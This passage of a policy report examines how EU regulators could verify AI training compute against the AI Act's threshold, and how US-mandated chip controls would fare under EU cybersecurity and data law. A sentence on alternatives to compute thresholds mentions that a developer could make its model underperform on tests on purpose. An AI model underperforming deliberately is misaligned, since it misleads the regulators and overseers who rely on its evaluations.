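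The evidence would be more valuable after the sale. If a rejected applicant complained, a market surveillance authority could ask for the logs and check which model had produced the score. Attestations could also help establish who was responsible. If an employer had retrained the model on its own staff records, that might count as a substantial modification and make the employer the provider. The original company could use the fingerprint of the version it had supplied to help show that the model had changed.

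Attestation could also show when the provider itself had changed the system. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, but software companies update their products often. The authority could see from a changed fingerprint that there had been an update, but not whether it corrected a spelling mistake or introduced a new scoring method. The provider would therefore need to keep a signed explanation with each version.

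The case for hardware evidence is stronger for biometric systems, because there is a notified body to receive it. The body could record the fingerprint of the version it tested and ask for attestations between audits during the four years a certificate can last. It could then detect a swapped model without holding a copy or visiting the data centre. This would make the certificate a better guide to the system people encounter, though the body would still have to test whether the system works equally well for different groups.

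The logging and cybersecurity standards would be the natural place to recognise attestation, because CEN and CENELEC haven't finished them. The standards could include it as an optional way to show that logs are intact and that the approved software is running. Giving it a larger role would be risky, because an authority with few staff might rely too heavily on a cryptographic check that takes seconds, when finding out whether a CV tool treats women fairly could take weeks.

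## Who checks the EU's training-compute threshold?

The exact amount of training compute can determine whether the AI Act's heaviest model duties apply to a large general-purpose model, though it hardly matters for the CV tool. The AI Office is responsible for checking that amount, but it relies on a figure the developer supplies.

### What happens above 10^25 FLOP

Article 51 presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, and must include evidence in the notification.

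It is unclear when a company "knows" that a future model will cross the threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends notification when the company commits its chips to the final training run. This is usually a few days to a few weeks before the run starts. Training then takes two to four months, so the AI Office would have time to prepare but no finished model to test yet.

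Article 55 requires the provider of a model in the systemic-risk class to reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model and test it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control and cyberattacks among the harms the Commission has in mind. Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that these duties may still apply if the company only uses the model internally.

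Article 53 requires the provider of any general-purpose model, including one below the threshold, to document the compute, training time and energy that went into it, and to give the AI Office this information on request. A company that estimates its model's training compute at 9 × 10^24 FLOP should therefore be able to show how it got that number.

### The AI Office's first requests

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules but not these duties, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model and order corrective steps. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can also restrict access to a model and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million,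 whichever is higher.

In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

So far the Office has mainly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the 29th. One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

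In October the Commission was reviewing the replies and had not named the companies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A request does not imply that a company has broken the law. But a provider can be fined for an incorrect or misleading answer, and the Office can evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient. As Mondaq describes them, neither set of requests focused on how much compute a model had used.

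The Office has some technical help from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. By evaluating a model, such experts could learn what it can do, but they would get only a rough idea of how many operations its training took.

### How many models are above the threshold?

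Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, plus 22 more that it can't confidently rule out. The newest entries date from mid-2025, so the number today is almost certainly higher. Epoch doesn't count separate versions built on the same large training run.

Epoch rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. For many of the others, the developer published too little information, so Epoch inferred the compute from the model's scores on standard tests. When Epoch tried this method on models whose compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, it put the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, below it.

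Many of the listed models also have more time to comply, because providers have until 2 August 2027 for any model they put on the EU market before 2 August 2025.

### Two ways to measure a training run

A provider can calculate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the peak FLOP per second of each chip, the seconds in use and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed achieved. A cloud company can use the same method to audit a customer. Utilisation is typically between 20% and 60% for language models because chips lose time waiting for data and for earlier calculations to finish.

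Suppose a developer trains a model on 5,000 H100s for 60 days at 40% utilisation, using 16-bit numbers. The H100's peak speed is 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, and 60 days is about 5.18 million seconds, so the total is about 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP. At 35% utilisation, it would be 9.0 × 10^24. The total for the same chips over 60 days can therefore be above or below the threshold, depending on utilisation.

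The compute estimate also depends on the number format. An H100 has twice the peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, so the same run in that format at 40% utilisation would come to about 2.05 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues recommend counting every operation equally, whatever its format, because models trained with the same number of operations perform about equally well.

The other method estimates compute from the model's design, using the same formula as for the CV tool: about 6 × parameters × training tokens. Of the six operations per parameter per token, two are for making the model's prediction and four are for working out how to correct its parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A more detailed calculation, which includes the extra work of processing long texts, gives 4.06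 × 10^25 FLOP.

Each method provides a check on the other. Meta used 16,384 H100s, which at 40% utilisation would take about 68 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a plausible length for a large training run. If Meta had reported a run of ten days, one of its figures would have to be wrong.

For models that use only part of their network for each token, the formula counts only the active parameters. A model with a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active at a time, would need about 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 20 trillion tokens. If all its parameters were active, it would need 1.2 × 10^26.

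### What does "cumulative" include?

The threshold applies to the "cumulative" compute used for training. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, says this covers compute used for activities meant to improve the model's capabilities before release. Modern training has many stages, and developers disagree about which should count. Erben and colleagues propose counting a computation if it directly changes the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the model's current state.

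| Activity | Would it count under the proposal? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run and later fine-tuning | Yes | Both change the released model's parameters |
| Self-play, in which a model generates its own training examples | Yes | The examples depend on what the model can do at that point |
| Learning from a larger "teacher" model's detailed outputs | The cost of running the teacher counts, but not the cost of training it | The outputs guide this model's training directly |
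| Generating reusable synthetic data | No | Other developers could train on the same data |
| Failed experiments and abandoned versions | No | They do not change the released model's parameters |
| Merging specialised versions of one base model | The base counts once, plus the extra training of each version | This avoids counting the shared work twice |

These choices can greatly change the total. DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move through self-play and about 10^11 FLOP to train on it. Leaving out self-play would have removed more than 99% of the total.

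The proposal conflicts with Recital 111, which counts synthetic data generation toward the threshold. If a developer used 9 × 10^24 FLOP for training and 2 × 10^24 to generate reusable synthetic data, its model would exceed the threshold under the recital but not under the proposal. The recital has more legal weight than an outside study, so a cautious provider would count the compute used to generate the data.

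Erben and colleagues would also let providers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together take less than 20% of the compute. This would save work, but a small share of the compute can have a noticeable effect. In one training stage, the model Tülu 405B learned from comparisons between good and bad answers. That stage took roughly 1/80,000 of the original model's training compute and raised its average test score from 58.2 to 61.2.

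#### Modified models

A company that trains someone else's model further may become a provider itself. Pinsent Masons' *EU moves to clarify AI Act scope for gen-AI* describes a one-third rule that the AI Office proposed in spring 2025. Under that proposal, a company would take on systemic-risk duties if its changes used more than a third of 10^25 FLOP. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would mean further training on about 1.4 trillion tokens. The AI Office knew of no modification that large at the time.

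The Commission's final guidelines of July 2025 kept the one-third fraction but normally apply it to the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train on about 5.2 trillion more tokens. If the modifier can't find out how much compute the original took, it uses a third of the legal threshold instead, so its duties may depend on how much another company discloses.

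### Checking a declared total

When the draft guidelines came out, Wouter Seinen, a technology lawyer at Pinsent Masons, said it was unclear how the Commission planned to audit training compute. Erben and colleagues suggest starting with the provider's own documents. Each provider would report both the hardware estimate and the parameter estimate, and the AI Office would compare them. For the 23 models with both estimates, the two differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average.

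The AI Office would then need a rule for combining the two estimates. The study's main text recommends the geometric mean, but its annex recommends the harmonic mean. If the estimates were 8 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, the geometric mean would be 1.02 × 10^25, just above the threshold, and the harmonic mean would be 9.9 × 10^24, just below it. The Commission would have to choose one method and probably allow a margin of error.

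Energy records provide a third estimate. At 10.2 kilowatts for each eight-chip unit, the run on 5,000 chips would use up to about 9.2 gigawatt-hours in 60 days, excluding cooling. A developer that claimed to have used half as many chips would have to explain the rest of the electricity.

Comparing documents would take the AI Office little work, and it already has the power to request them. But the method catches large errors much better than small lies. Erben and colleagues treat a gap of more than tenfold between the estimates as evidence of non-compliance. A developer whose model really took 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP could halve the reported total by understating both its training tokens and its chip-hours. The two estimates would still agree, and without reliable energy records the AI Office might not notice.

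#### Asking the cloud company

Many developers rent chips from companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which keep records for billing. The records show how many chips a customer had, how they were connected and how long the customer used them. A customer that had 20,000 closely connected chips for three months probably trained a large model. Data on network traffic and chip activity could make such estimates more precise.

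The AI Office could use these records to check a developer's figures against those of a separate company. The records would be less independent when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group, as Google's do. A developer could also split its work between several cloud companies.

The legal obstacles are larger than the technical ones. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and Erben and colleagues find it unclear whether the AI Act gives officials access to cloud companies' data. They suggest a voluntary system in which developers ask their cloud companies to confirm their compute figures. Honest developers might welcome this, but a developer that had understated its compute would have no reason to take part.

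### Finding runs that nobody declared

If a company never reports a model, the AI Office has no declaration to check, but it could start by identifying which companies are able to train one. About 4,900 H100s at 40% utilisation can perform 10^25 operations in 60 days, and relatively few companies have that many. Some announce their purchases. Meta, for example, said it was acquiring 350,000 H100s. Erben and colleagues also suggest asking chip sellers to disclose large sales and requiring cloud companies to identify big customers, much as banks must.

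Satellite images and energy data could reveal unannounced clusters. The study treats such monitoring as a last resort because it is intrusive. A cluster's existence also doesn't show that its owner trained a model above the threshold, or that the model is on the EU market.

The AI Office could instead estimate training compute from a model's performance. If a model did as well as others trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP but its developer reported 5 × 10^24, the Office could ask why. Epoch AI already uses public leaderboards to look for large models in this way. But the developer may have used better data or a more efficient method, and Epoch's error with Qwen shows how easily such an estimate can put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. The estimate would therefore be a reason to ask questions but weak evidence for a fine.

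Employees could provide better evidence. The study recommended protected channels for whistleblowers, and the AI Office now has one. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), staff and contractors can submit reports through a secure inbox and answer follow-up questions without giving their names. An engineer who worked on an undeclared run could tell the Office which cluster the company used and when. Companies that build on another developer's model have a separate complaint channel.

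### What would signed chip counts add?

Signed counts from on-chip meters could replace the developer's own figures for the number of chips, training time and utilisation. O'Gara and colleagues suggest such reports could do this without exposing the developer's trade secrets.

They would be most useful for proving that a model is below the threshold. If a company's chips performed only 4 × 10^24 operations in total before it released a model, and it had no other computing power, the model cannot have used more. The AI Office would not need to know what each chip was doing.

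For a large developer, the signed total is much weaker evidence of whether any one model crossed the threshold. A company running 20,000 H100s at 40% utilisation performs about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. The total would be the same whether it trained one model with 10^26 FLOP and used the rest to serve customers, or trained 30 models with 8 × 10^24 FLOP each, all below the threshold.

To tell these cases apart, someone has to match the operations to particular models. Erben and colleagues point out that current tools can't measure how separate programs share a single GPU. If one program trains a model in 16-bit arithmetic while another runs a finished model in 8-bit, even converting the chip's activity into FLOP becomes difficult.

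Cloud records could show which customer used the chips and when. Snapshots of the model, as in Shavit's proposal, could link the chips' operations to its development. The AI Office would still have to decide whether the synthetic data counted, and whether two related models were separate or versions of one.

Clusters also produce a lot of records. In a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, hardware fails about every 30 minutes, and the operator keeps moving work to other chips. Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators accept averages for the whole cluster instead of a log from every chip. Signed logs might make records from every chip practical, because software could add them up automatically, but the software would also have to recognise replaced chips and missing periods.

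Erben and colleagues think Shavit's full system of chip logs and inspections could be highly effective. Until the technology is ready, cloud records seem more practical, since cloud companies already collect most of the data.

### Should the threshold rise?

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. They argue that the current threshold now covers too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and that the AI Office should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Epoch's list has numerical estimates of training compute for 25 of its 33 models, and only two of those 25, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, are above 10^26.

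Better algorithms are an argument for lowering the threshold, because a model that needed 10^25 FLOP to train a few years ago might need much less today. The Commission would have to lower it to keep covering every model with a given level of ability, but would have to raise it as training runs grow if the purpose is to cover only the leading models.

The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities refers to the most advanced models, which supports raising the threshold. The Commission could still classify smaller models individually, but gathering evidence about what each one can do takes more work than applying a presumption.

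A higher threshold would need regular updates too. Training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, and at that rate a tenfold increase in the threshold would offset only about a year and a half of growth. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its low and high estimates for 2027 were about 10 and 80. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year.

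Others doubt that compute should have such a central role. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) argue that compute may quickly become a poor guide to risk as developers get more out of small, specialised models. They want the AI Office to reconsider how it uses the thresholds. Their paper, for the think tank CERRE, received support or input from Amazon and Microsoft, among others.

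The alternatives to a compute threshold also have problems. A limit based on training cost would need adjusting as chips became cheaper, and officials would have to decide whether to include salaries and experiments. Test scores measure ability more directly, but they are available only after training, and a developer could make its model underperform on purpose.

*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the Commission had not committed to changing the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. The Commission has since begun a review. Raising the threshold would probably make checking easier, because fewer companies have enough chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP and such runs are harder to hide. The measurement errors would remain, and if two estimates of a model's compute can differ by a factor of two,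 some cases will be disputed wherever the threshold is.

### How the US and EU numbers compare

At 40% utilisation, the 758 H100s that exceed the US remote access threshold perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. They would need about 386 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, or about 193 days in 8-bit arithmetic.

Large training runs usually take two to four months. In four months, 758 H100s would perform about 3.1 × 10^24 operations in 16-bit arithmetic and 6.2 × 10^24 in 8-bit. A Chinese company that stayed below the US threshold at a single site would therefore be unlikely to reach the EU's threshold in a run of normal length. Reaching it in 60 days with 16-bit arithmetic would require more than six times the computing capacity at which the US rule applies.

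| | US remote access rule | EU systemic-risk presumption |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 12 million TPP | 10^25 FLOP |
| What it measures | Computing capacity available to customers | Work that went into one model |
| Whose use counts | All covered companies at a data centre and any linked sites | The model's provider, wherever it has its headquarters |
| Effect of 8-bit arithmetic | None for an H100, because TPP adjusts for bit length | The total can grow twice as fast |
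| Running a finished model for customers | Counts, apart from exempt recommender systems | Does not count |
| Effect of time | None | The total grows throughout training |

The numbers differ because the US rule is meant to limit how much advanced computing particular companies can use, whatever the purpose, while the EU rule is meant to identify models that might be dangerous, no matter who trains them.

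If a Chinese company rents 800 H100s in Malaysia to run a chatbot, the US rule can apply from the first day, even if the company never trains a model there. If a French company trains a model on 5,000 of its own H100s in France for two months, the US threshold doesn't apply, but the model may cross the EU threshold.

The same chip meter could help both regulators, but each would need more than the meter provides. BIS would also need ownership records, and the AI Office would have to match operations to models even if every customer was European.

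## Can chips with US-mandated controls be sold and trusted in Europe?

If the United States requires location checks or operating licences in the AI chips it exports, European data centres will buy some of those chips. EU law doesn't ban such functions by name, but a chip that has them must meet the EU's security rules. European buyers would also have to decide how far to rely on hardware that a foreign company or government could monitor or stop.

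### One chip, several laws

Suppose a German cloud company installs servers with Nvidia's B200 chips in Frankfurt. Nvidia designed the chips in the United States and TSMC made them in Taiwan, so US export rules apply through the foreign direct product rule, even after delivery. The cloud company can normally receive the chips without a US licence, but a German subsidiary of a Chinese group would need one. The cloud company may need a licence later if it lets Chinese customers use 334 or more B200s, enough to exceed the remote access rule's threshold.

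If the company sold its used servers to a buyer in Malaysia, it would need a BIS licence for the re-export. It might also need an authorisation from the German export authority, which would not replace the US licence. The EU's 2021 Dual-Use Regulation requires an authorisation to export listed goods with both civilian and military uses from the EU. An unlisted chip can also need one if it is meant for military use in a country under an arms embargo.

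EU and US rules also restrict different things. EU law lets most dual-use goods move freely from Frankfurt to Paris, but US rules still restrict who may receive the chip. The EU regulation has no equivalent of the US limit of 12 million TPP on renting out chips that stay where they are.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when the chip handles information about identifiable people, such as the applicants whose CVs a hiring tool scores. A location check would probably fall outside it, because a serial number and a delay measurement normally describe a company's equipment. That could change if the check also reported an employee's account name. The company sending the report would then need a legal basis, such as its legitimate interests. A US rule would not count as a "legal obligation", because the obligation must come from EU or member-state law. These are inferences from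 the GDPR's general rules, and no data-protection authority appears to have ruled on chip location checks.

| Law | Who has the duty | When it matters for the Frankfurt chips |
|---|---|---|
| US export rules | Nvidia, the server maker and later the cloud company | On delivery, on resale, and when Chinese customers use enough of the chips |
| EU dual-use law | Whoever exports the chips from the EU | When listed chips leave the EU, or unlisted ones leave for certain military uses |
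| Cyber Resilience Act | The manufacturer, and to a lesser degree importers and distributors | On sale in the EU from December 2027; reporting duties since September 2026 |
| GDPR | Whoever decides why and how to process personal data | When the chips, or reports about them, involve identifiable people |
| AI Act | Providers and deployers of the AI that runs on the chips | Depends on the AI system's purpose or the model's training compute |

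### How the Cyber Resilience Act treats processors

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), or CRA, sets security requirements for hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Before selling such a product in the EU, the manufacturer must assess its security risks, show that it meets the requirements and add the CE marking. It must then deal with vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

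Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027. Chips that reach the EU market before then are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards. The reporting duties also cover older products and took effect on 11 September 2026, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) confirms. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw must send EU cybersecurity authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72.

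For CRA reporting, an attacker is someone acting without the system owner's permission. If hackers used a chip's location function to break into the Frankfurt data centre, Nvidia would have to report it. If a smuggler disabled the function on chips it owned, Nvidia would apparently not have to report it under the CRA, although BIS would very much want to know.

#### Which category would an AI chip be in?

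Manufacturers can assess most products themselves. The CRA applies stricter procedures to "important" products, which it divides into two classes. Class I includes microprocessors and custom-designed chips "with security-related functionalities". Manufacturers of these chips can avoid an outside assessment only if they fully apply a recognised standard or its equivalent. Tamper-resistant microprocessors are in Class II and always need an outside assessment or an EU cybersecurity certificate.

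The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) describes these categories in more detail. A Class I chip has features such as secure key storage or a trusted execution environment that help protect other products, networks or services. The B200's confidential computing probably meets that part of the description. But a microprocessor must also perform "central processing functions", which a separate processor normally performs in a server. A custom chip must be designed for a specific function or application, which seems to fit Google's machine-learning chips better than Nvidia's more general ones. None of these descriptions mentions GPUs. Class I is therefore plausible for a B200 sold on its own, but this is an inference.

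Many B200s will arrive inside finished servers. Under the CRA, a server does not move into Class I just because it contains a Class I chip. Its maker might be able to assess the server without an outside assessor, but would have to take the chip's security into account.

The standards for the Cyber Resilience Act are also late. The first came out on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. It sets general principles, and more than 30 standards are in preparation, including some for microprocessors. If no suitable standard or equivalent exists when the main duties begin, a Class I chip will have to go to an outside assessor.

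An AI chip in a tamper-resistant FlexHEG enclosure might fall into Class II or a stricter category. CENELEC's *Cybersecurity requirements for tamper-resistant microprocessors and microcontrollers* (2026), a draft standard, covers attackers with "low but non-negligible attack potential", which corresponds to levels 2 and 3 on a five-level scale of resistance to attack. Meeting the standard would be little evidence that a FlexHEG could resist a state, the attacker its designers worry about most.

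#### The link to the AI Act

If a high-risk AI system is also a CRA product and meets the CRA's requirements, it also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of the AI Act's Article 15. The manufacturer's CRA declaration must show that the product reaches the level of protection Article 15 requires. One technical file can serve both laws, and the AI Act's market surveillance authority supervises compliance with both. The provider still needs separate evidence of accuracy and robustness.

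A hiring tool sold as an online service would probably not benefit. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises non-binding Commission guidance adopted in July 2026, under which software that customers only use remotely is normally outside the CRA. A version that employers installed on their own servers could qualify. The Commission has indicated it may publish guidance on how the CRA and the AI Act overlap.

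### Would a location check or a licence pass?

No EU authority appears to have said whether a chip with a US-mandated control would comply with the CRA. In the table below, the requirements come from Annex I of the CRA, and the other two columns are legal inference.

| CRA requirement | Location check | Operating licence |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the ways an attacker could get in | Adds a message channel, though the chip can already sign attestations | Adds a channel whose misuse could stop the chip |
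| Keep essential functions available, even after an incident | Little effect if a failed check only produces a report | Hard to meet if a failed renewal stops the chip |
| Protect commands and settings from changes the user has not authorised | Little effect | Depends on whether accepting the licence at purchase counts as authorisation |
| Process only the data needed for the product's intended purpose | Easier to meet with a pass-or-fail result than with a location history | Easy to meet if renewal needs only a chip identifier and a random number |
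| Let users postpone automatic security updates | Little effect | Conflicts if the chip stops unless the owner installs an update by a deadline |

The rule on unnecessary data covers all data, so it could restrict location records even when the GDPR doesn't apply. Nvidia would have some influence over what counts as necessary, because a manufacturer defines its product's intended purpose in its instructions and sales materials. If Nvidia's materials described location checks as part of the B200's purpose, the location records would be easier to justify.

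The risk to availability would depend partly on how long each licence lasted. If a licence lasted 30 days and the owner renewed it after 15, the chip would stop only if the issuer's server was down for the remaining 15 days. In Petrie's example of the embedded off-switch, each security block receives two licences a day, so an outage of about 12 hours could stop every chip in the data centre. A European assessor would probably prefer longer licences, while BIS would want shorter ones.

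BIS's demand for a control probably wouldn't excuse a security weakness in it. According to Orrick, the Commission's guidance says manufacturers must judge risks against the level of security the law requires, not against their own commercial strategy or costs. By the same reasoning, Nvidia could not use its US obligations to justify a serious risk. A well-designed location check would probably pass. An operating licence might also pass, but the manufacturer would have to show that ordinary failures and attacks on the renewal system would not stop lawful users' work.

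Nvidia might have to prepare its European assessment before it knows exactly what the US requires. If the Chip Security Act became law on 20 December 2026, the Commerce Department's final rule would be due nine days after the CRA's main duties begin.

A software update that adds a control to older chips counts as a substantial modification if it changes their intended purpose or significantly alters their security risks. Firmware that made the chips depend on a licence would probably qualify, while firmware that only let them respond to a landmark might not. Orrick notes that if a product was sold before the deadline, even a substantial modification would not require the whole product to comply.

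A national authority can still order changes to a compliant chip, or remove it from the market, if it poses a significant cybersecurity risk and also endangers people's safety, fundamental rights, essential services or another public interest. When judging cybersecurity risk, authorities must also consider "non-technical risk factors". EU officials generally use this term for matters such as a foreign government's influence over a supplier. They developed the idea mainly with Chinese telecoms equipment in mind, but the CRA does not limit it to China.

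### Is a mandated function a backdoor?

Nvidia rejected built-in controls in an August 2025 blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Reber argued that an off-switch would give attackers a single point from which to disable the company's chips, which are used in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and many other systems. Nvidia did not object to optional monitoring software that customers know about and control.

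The post followed questions from China. After the US lifted its restrictions on the H20, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip had a backdoor, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that the regulator was concerned about possible "tracking and positioning" functions. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors and published its post in Chinese as well as English. Mandatory location checks were only a proposal in Congress at the time, but Nvidia had to defend a chip already on sale partly because of what future chips might contain. The questioning is not evidence that the H20 had a hidden function.

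The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a Washington policy group, raised similar concerns about the original Chip Security Act. It warned that attackers might use a flaw in the location function to find or disrupt chips in military or government buildings. Older chips could keep such a flaw for years. It also argued that the extra components and processing could slow the chips, and that foreign customers might turn to other suppliers, including Chinese ones.

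Both Nvidia and the Center cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) introduced in 1993. Clipper encrypted phone calls but attached a data field that let the government recover the key. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that a user could, in about 65,000 attempts, find a fake field that other Clipper chips would accept, because the chip checked the field with only a 16-bit checksum. Blaze's attack let users keep their encryption while shutting the government out, although the Center describes it as unauthorised access through the backdoor. The attack is therefore better evidence that owners can defeat a mandated control than that strangers can exploit one. Critics of Clipper also feared that someone might steal the stored keys, and the keys used to issue chip licences would carry the same risk.

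A location check does not need stored customer keys or a kill switch. The original Chip Security Act would have required location checks, but for disabling smuggled chips it would have required only a study of possible methods. The Center therefore went too far in saying that manufacturers would in effect install a kill switch. The June 2026 version does not direct the Commerce Department to require a kill switch.

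The function would still add some risk. Code that answers outside messages can contain bugs, and an attacker who used one to take over the chip's firmware might be able to stop the chip anyway. Nvidia could reduce this risk by keeping the signing code small and separate, and by having the owner's server start each exchange so that outsiders could not contact the chip directly. With those precautions, the extra risk looks modest for a data centre that already uses remote attestation.

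The objection is stronger against an operating licence. An attacker who blocked renewals by flooding the licence server with traffic could stop chips without finding any flaw in them.

Nvidia's position has also become harder to maintain. In its 2025 post, the company defended monitoring software as optional and under the user's control, but since November 2026 it has been making its location software compulsory for some overseas cloud providers. Compulsory location software is still far from a hardware off-switch, but those customers no longer have the choice that Nvidia used to distinguish acceptable software from a backdoor.

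### Who could observe or disable European computing?

European data centres already depend on American decisions. Nvidia signs the firmware their chips run, and the US government can restrict future deliveries. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule put only ten of the EU's 27 members in its most favoured tier, so even close allies can't assume US policy will treat them alike.

With a location check, whoever ran the landmarks would know which chips in Europe were online and roughly where they were, and could notice when a large new cluster started up. The check wouldn't reveal what the chips were computing. A usage meter would give whoever received its reports a better idea of how heavily a company used its chips.

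The US can already keep Europe from getting more chips by refusing export licences. If chips also needed operating licences from the US, it could stop chips that Europeans had already bought from working by refusing to renew those licences. The US might never do this to an ally, but a hospital or defence ministry would have to plan for the possibility. Ansari lists sovereignty concerns among the main threats to governing AI through computing power.

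The EU's recent proposals aim to reduce this dependence without excluding American suppliers. ABI Research's *Chips Act 2.0, Cloud Sovereignty Framework & U.K. AI Hardware Plan* describes two of them. The Commission presented Chips Act 2.0 on 3 June 2026 to reduce the EU's reliance on other countries for chip design and advanced manufacturing. The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would create four assurance levels for cloud services used by public bodies and critical industries. Buyers would choose a level according to risk, and the levels would partly reflect dependence on foreign suppliers. Most of the market would stay open, and the Commission could recognise providers from outside the EU.

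The Commission's existing Cloud Sovereignty Framework, from October 2025, shows how such ratings might work. It scores a service on eight objectives, including its supply chain and technology, and the lowest score becomes the overall rating, so a service that scores 2 on its supply chain can't get more than 2 overall. According to ABI Research, the framework's guidance states that the top level, "full digital sovereignty", cannot be reached with today's hardware supply chain.

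A Frankfurt cloud company using B200s would therefore fall short of the top level with or without a US-mandated control. A control that let a US agency stop the chips might lower the company's rating further, while a location check the operator could inspect might make little difference. This is an inference, because the proposals are not yet law and the Commission has not published a rating for such chips.

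European customers have few alternatives to US chips for now. ABI Research considers it impossible to build leading AI systems in Europe without suppliers such as Nvidia and AMD. The Center's warning about lost sales is therefore more convincing over the next decade than over the next year. If an operating licence led European governments to fund local alternatives, the US could eventually lose sales and influence over what the chips contain.

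### Designs meant to earn trust

Publishing the design of the security hardware is one way to reassure foreign buyers. Aarne and Petrie point to three open-source projects that engineers could use in a FlexHEG's guarantee processor: OpenTitan and Caliptra, which are designs for the part of a chip that checks its firmware and protects its keys, and seL4, an operating-system kernel. They argue that an open, patient process would probably produce better security than a commercial one, because chip companies hurry to release new products and buyers cannot easily judge how secure those products are.

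Publishing a chip's design doesn't expose every flaw in it. Aarne and Petrie note suspicions that the NSA deliberately weakened two encryption standards, including a published method for generating random numbers. They therefore suggest that rival states review a design together and make its designers justify each choice. Buyers would also need evidence that the factory had made the chip as designed. One safeguard would be to assign finished devices to customers at random, so that nobody could steer a compromised batch to a European data centre.

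Another approach is for companies to collect location data and give governments only what they need. Nvidia's location software is an early example. A European company could go further by running the landmarks itself and telling BIS only whether each chip passed the location check. The choice of company matters because US officials might still be able to demand the data if Nvidia held it.

Shared control of the keys might limit the power of whoever issues operating licences, but it is easy to get wrong because a chip stops working when its licence is not renewed. If BIS and an EU agency both had to sign each renewal, either could stop Europe's chips by refusing, so Europe would still have no protection against a US shutdown. If one signature were enough, the EU agency could keep the chips running against US wishes, but BIS could no longer cut off a company that the EU agency chose to support.

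A compromise would be to have three key holders and require two signatures. With *n* key holders and *k* required signatures, a chip stops only if at least *n* − *k* + 1 holders refuse. Here, two of the three would have to refuse, so Europe would care a great deal about who held the third key.

Aarne and Petrie also consider a device with two security processors, each made by a different group of countries. The device would lock down if their outputs differed, so a hidden flaw in one processor could not by itself allow something forbidden. They suggest this might raise the cost of the security hardware from, say, 5% to 10% of the cost of the AI chip. But a processor made to produce wrong outputs could also lock the device, so the design is better at enforcing rules than at protecting access to computing. Aarne and Petrie advise against letting one side make the only guarantee processor for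 the other side's chips, because the maker could use flaws in the licence system to restrict those chips.

| Design | Concern it addresses | How far it has been built |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source security hardware | Hidden flaws in the design | OpenTitan, Caliptra and seL4 exist; FlexHEG still requires R&D |
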